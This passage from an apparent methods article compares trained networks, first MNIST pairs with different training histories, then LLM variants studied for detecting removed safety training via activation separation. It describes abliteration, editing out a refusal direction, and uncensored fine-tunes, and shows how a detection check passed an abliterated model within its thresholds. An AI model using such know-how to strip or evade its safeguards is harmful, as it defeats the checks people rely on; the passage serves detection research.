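Here layers 1 and 2 are the second convolutional layer and the fully connected layer after it. The matched pairs averaged a score of 0.139 (95% interval 0.127 to 0.153), where 0 would mean perfect agreement. They also gave different answers on 3.06% of the test images.

That disagreement is large for networks this accurate. After 10,000 updates on all ten digits, the two networks in a pair misclassified an average of 1.40% and 1.52% of images across the full set of 20 pairs, so they could have disagreed on at most about 2.9%. They disagreed on 2.74%, so although their error rates were similar, both were wrong about the same image less than 0.2% of the time.

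The difference in activations didn't fade with more training. In five pairs that Mutlu trained for 50,000 updates, it was 0.190 at the end. Pairs that learned upright and rotated digits in opposite orders also had a difference of 0.162, so the effect isn't specific to learning different digits first. But without pairs with the same history that saw the images in a different order, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the early training and how much would appear between any two training runs.

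Probes would have missed most of the difference. Mutlu trained new linear classifiers on the activations, and their accuracy differed between the two histories by only 0.09 points with 500 examples per digit and by 0.58 points with 50. The two networks contained nearly the same information about the digits but arranged it differently, so a classifier needed more examples to extract it equally well from both.

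These are small networks doing an easy task, so the figures don't carry over to language models. They do show that networks with equal accuracy can have different activations and even make different mistakes. If two language models with equal accuracy had different circuit scores, the difference could be real and still have little effect on how safely they behave.

### Variants of one base model

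Comparing variants of one base model holds its architecture, size and pretraining fixed, which matching on a test score can't do. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, measured 14 models from four families, including several variants with different safety training. The activation measure was how far apart a model places harmful requests and similar harmless ones, such as building a bomb and building a birdhouse. With $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ for the average positions of the two groups along the line that joins their centres, and $s$ for the typical spread within a group, it is

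$$\text{separation} = \frac{\mu^+ - \mu^-}{s}$$

Models with greater separation complied less often with 20 harmful requests. The Pearson correlation was -0.546 (p = 0.043), but the rank correlation was only -0.423 and not statistically significant.

Messenger names three outliers, which had fairly high separation but complied with nearly everything. Two are "abliterated" models, which were edited to suppress the direction in their activations associated with refusal. The third, DarkIdol, is a version of Llama fine-tuned to be uncensored. Without these three, the correlation would be about -0.77. But a safety check needs to catch models like these, so leaving them out would make the measure look better than it is.

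Much of the overall correlation comes from differences between families. Five of the 14 models derive from Llama 3.1 8B, and among those the correlation is about -0.06. With five models the interval runs from -0.89 to 0.87, so this doesn't show that the relationship is absent. Comparing each variant with its own instruction-tuned relative is more informative:

| Model | Separation | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
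| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 5.67 | 57% |
| DarkIdol | 5.45 | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, abliterated | 3.33 | 93% |
| Dolphin 2.9.4, uncensored | 1.38 | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base model | 0.69 | 75% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 4.66 | 5% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct, abliterated | 4.54 | 100% |

Every variant has lower separation and higher compliance than the instruction-tuned model it is compared with, but a larger drop in separation doesn't always come with a larger rise in compliance. Gemma's separation fell by 0.12 while its compliance rose by 95 points. The Llama base model's separation is 4.98 lower than the instruction-tuned model's, but its compliance is only 18 points higher. The small changes in separation are well within the measurement error. Each value comes from 16 pairs of requests, and the intervals for the two Gemma models, 2.91 to 7.21 and 2.53 to 6.61, mostly overlap.

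The outliers probably occur because separation measures whether a model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests, not how it responds. DarkIdol apparently still makes the distinction but no longer refuses harmful requests. Xun's study of Pythia checkpoints found a similar gap, where probes could detect answers that had little effect on the output.

Messenger also compares the direction of the separating line in each variant with its direction in the original model, and reports that this detects the abliterated Gemma. The evidence for this is thin, because both measurements at the layer the method selects were within Messenger's limits. The similarity was 0.83 (the minimum was 0.8), and the separation had changed by about 15% (the maximum was 20%). The similarity fell below 0.8 only at some other layers.

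Variants of one base model can still differ in capability. Messenger's comparison does not test capability, so some of the differences in compliance may reflect how well each variant follows instructions. The Llama base model, for instance, was not trained as an assistant, and the automatic check counted many replies as compliance only because they contained no refusal phrase. Adding a variant fine-tuned for equally long on harmless data would help separate the effect of removing safety training from the effect of further training in general.

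### Which quantity to match

The right quantity to match depends on the claim:

| Claim | What to match | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| A training method strengthens a circuit on a fixed budget | Training compute | Loss and accuracy |
| A training method strengthens a circuit at a given level of ability | Loss on the same text | Compute and the amount of training text |
| A circuit explains more of one model's behaviour than another's | Full-model margin on the same prompts, circuit size and search method | General capability |
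| Two models behave alike but work differently | Answers to each question | Behaviour on other questions |
| Safety training changed an internal measurement | Base model and amount of fine-tuning | Capability, which needs its own test |

Researchers usually can't match models on both compute and loss. To compare Sabry and Belz's largest models at equal loss, someone could train the ordinary model on less text so that its perplexity was also 14.9, but it would then have used less compute. A complete shorter run would be better than an early checkpoint of the long one, because the learning rate falls during a run and an early checkpoint hasn't been through the final stage, when the rate is lowest.

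If copying snippets weaken a model's reliance on induction heads partly by displacing natural text, a comparison at equal compute includes that effect, while one at equal loss removes much of it. A developer deciding whether to add the snippets therefore needs the result at equal compute, while a researcher who wants to know whether the snippets themselves make induction heads more redundant needs the result at equal loss.
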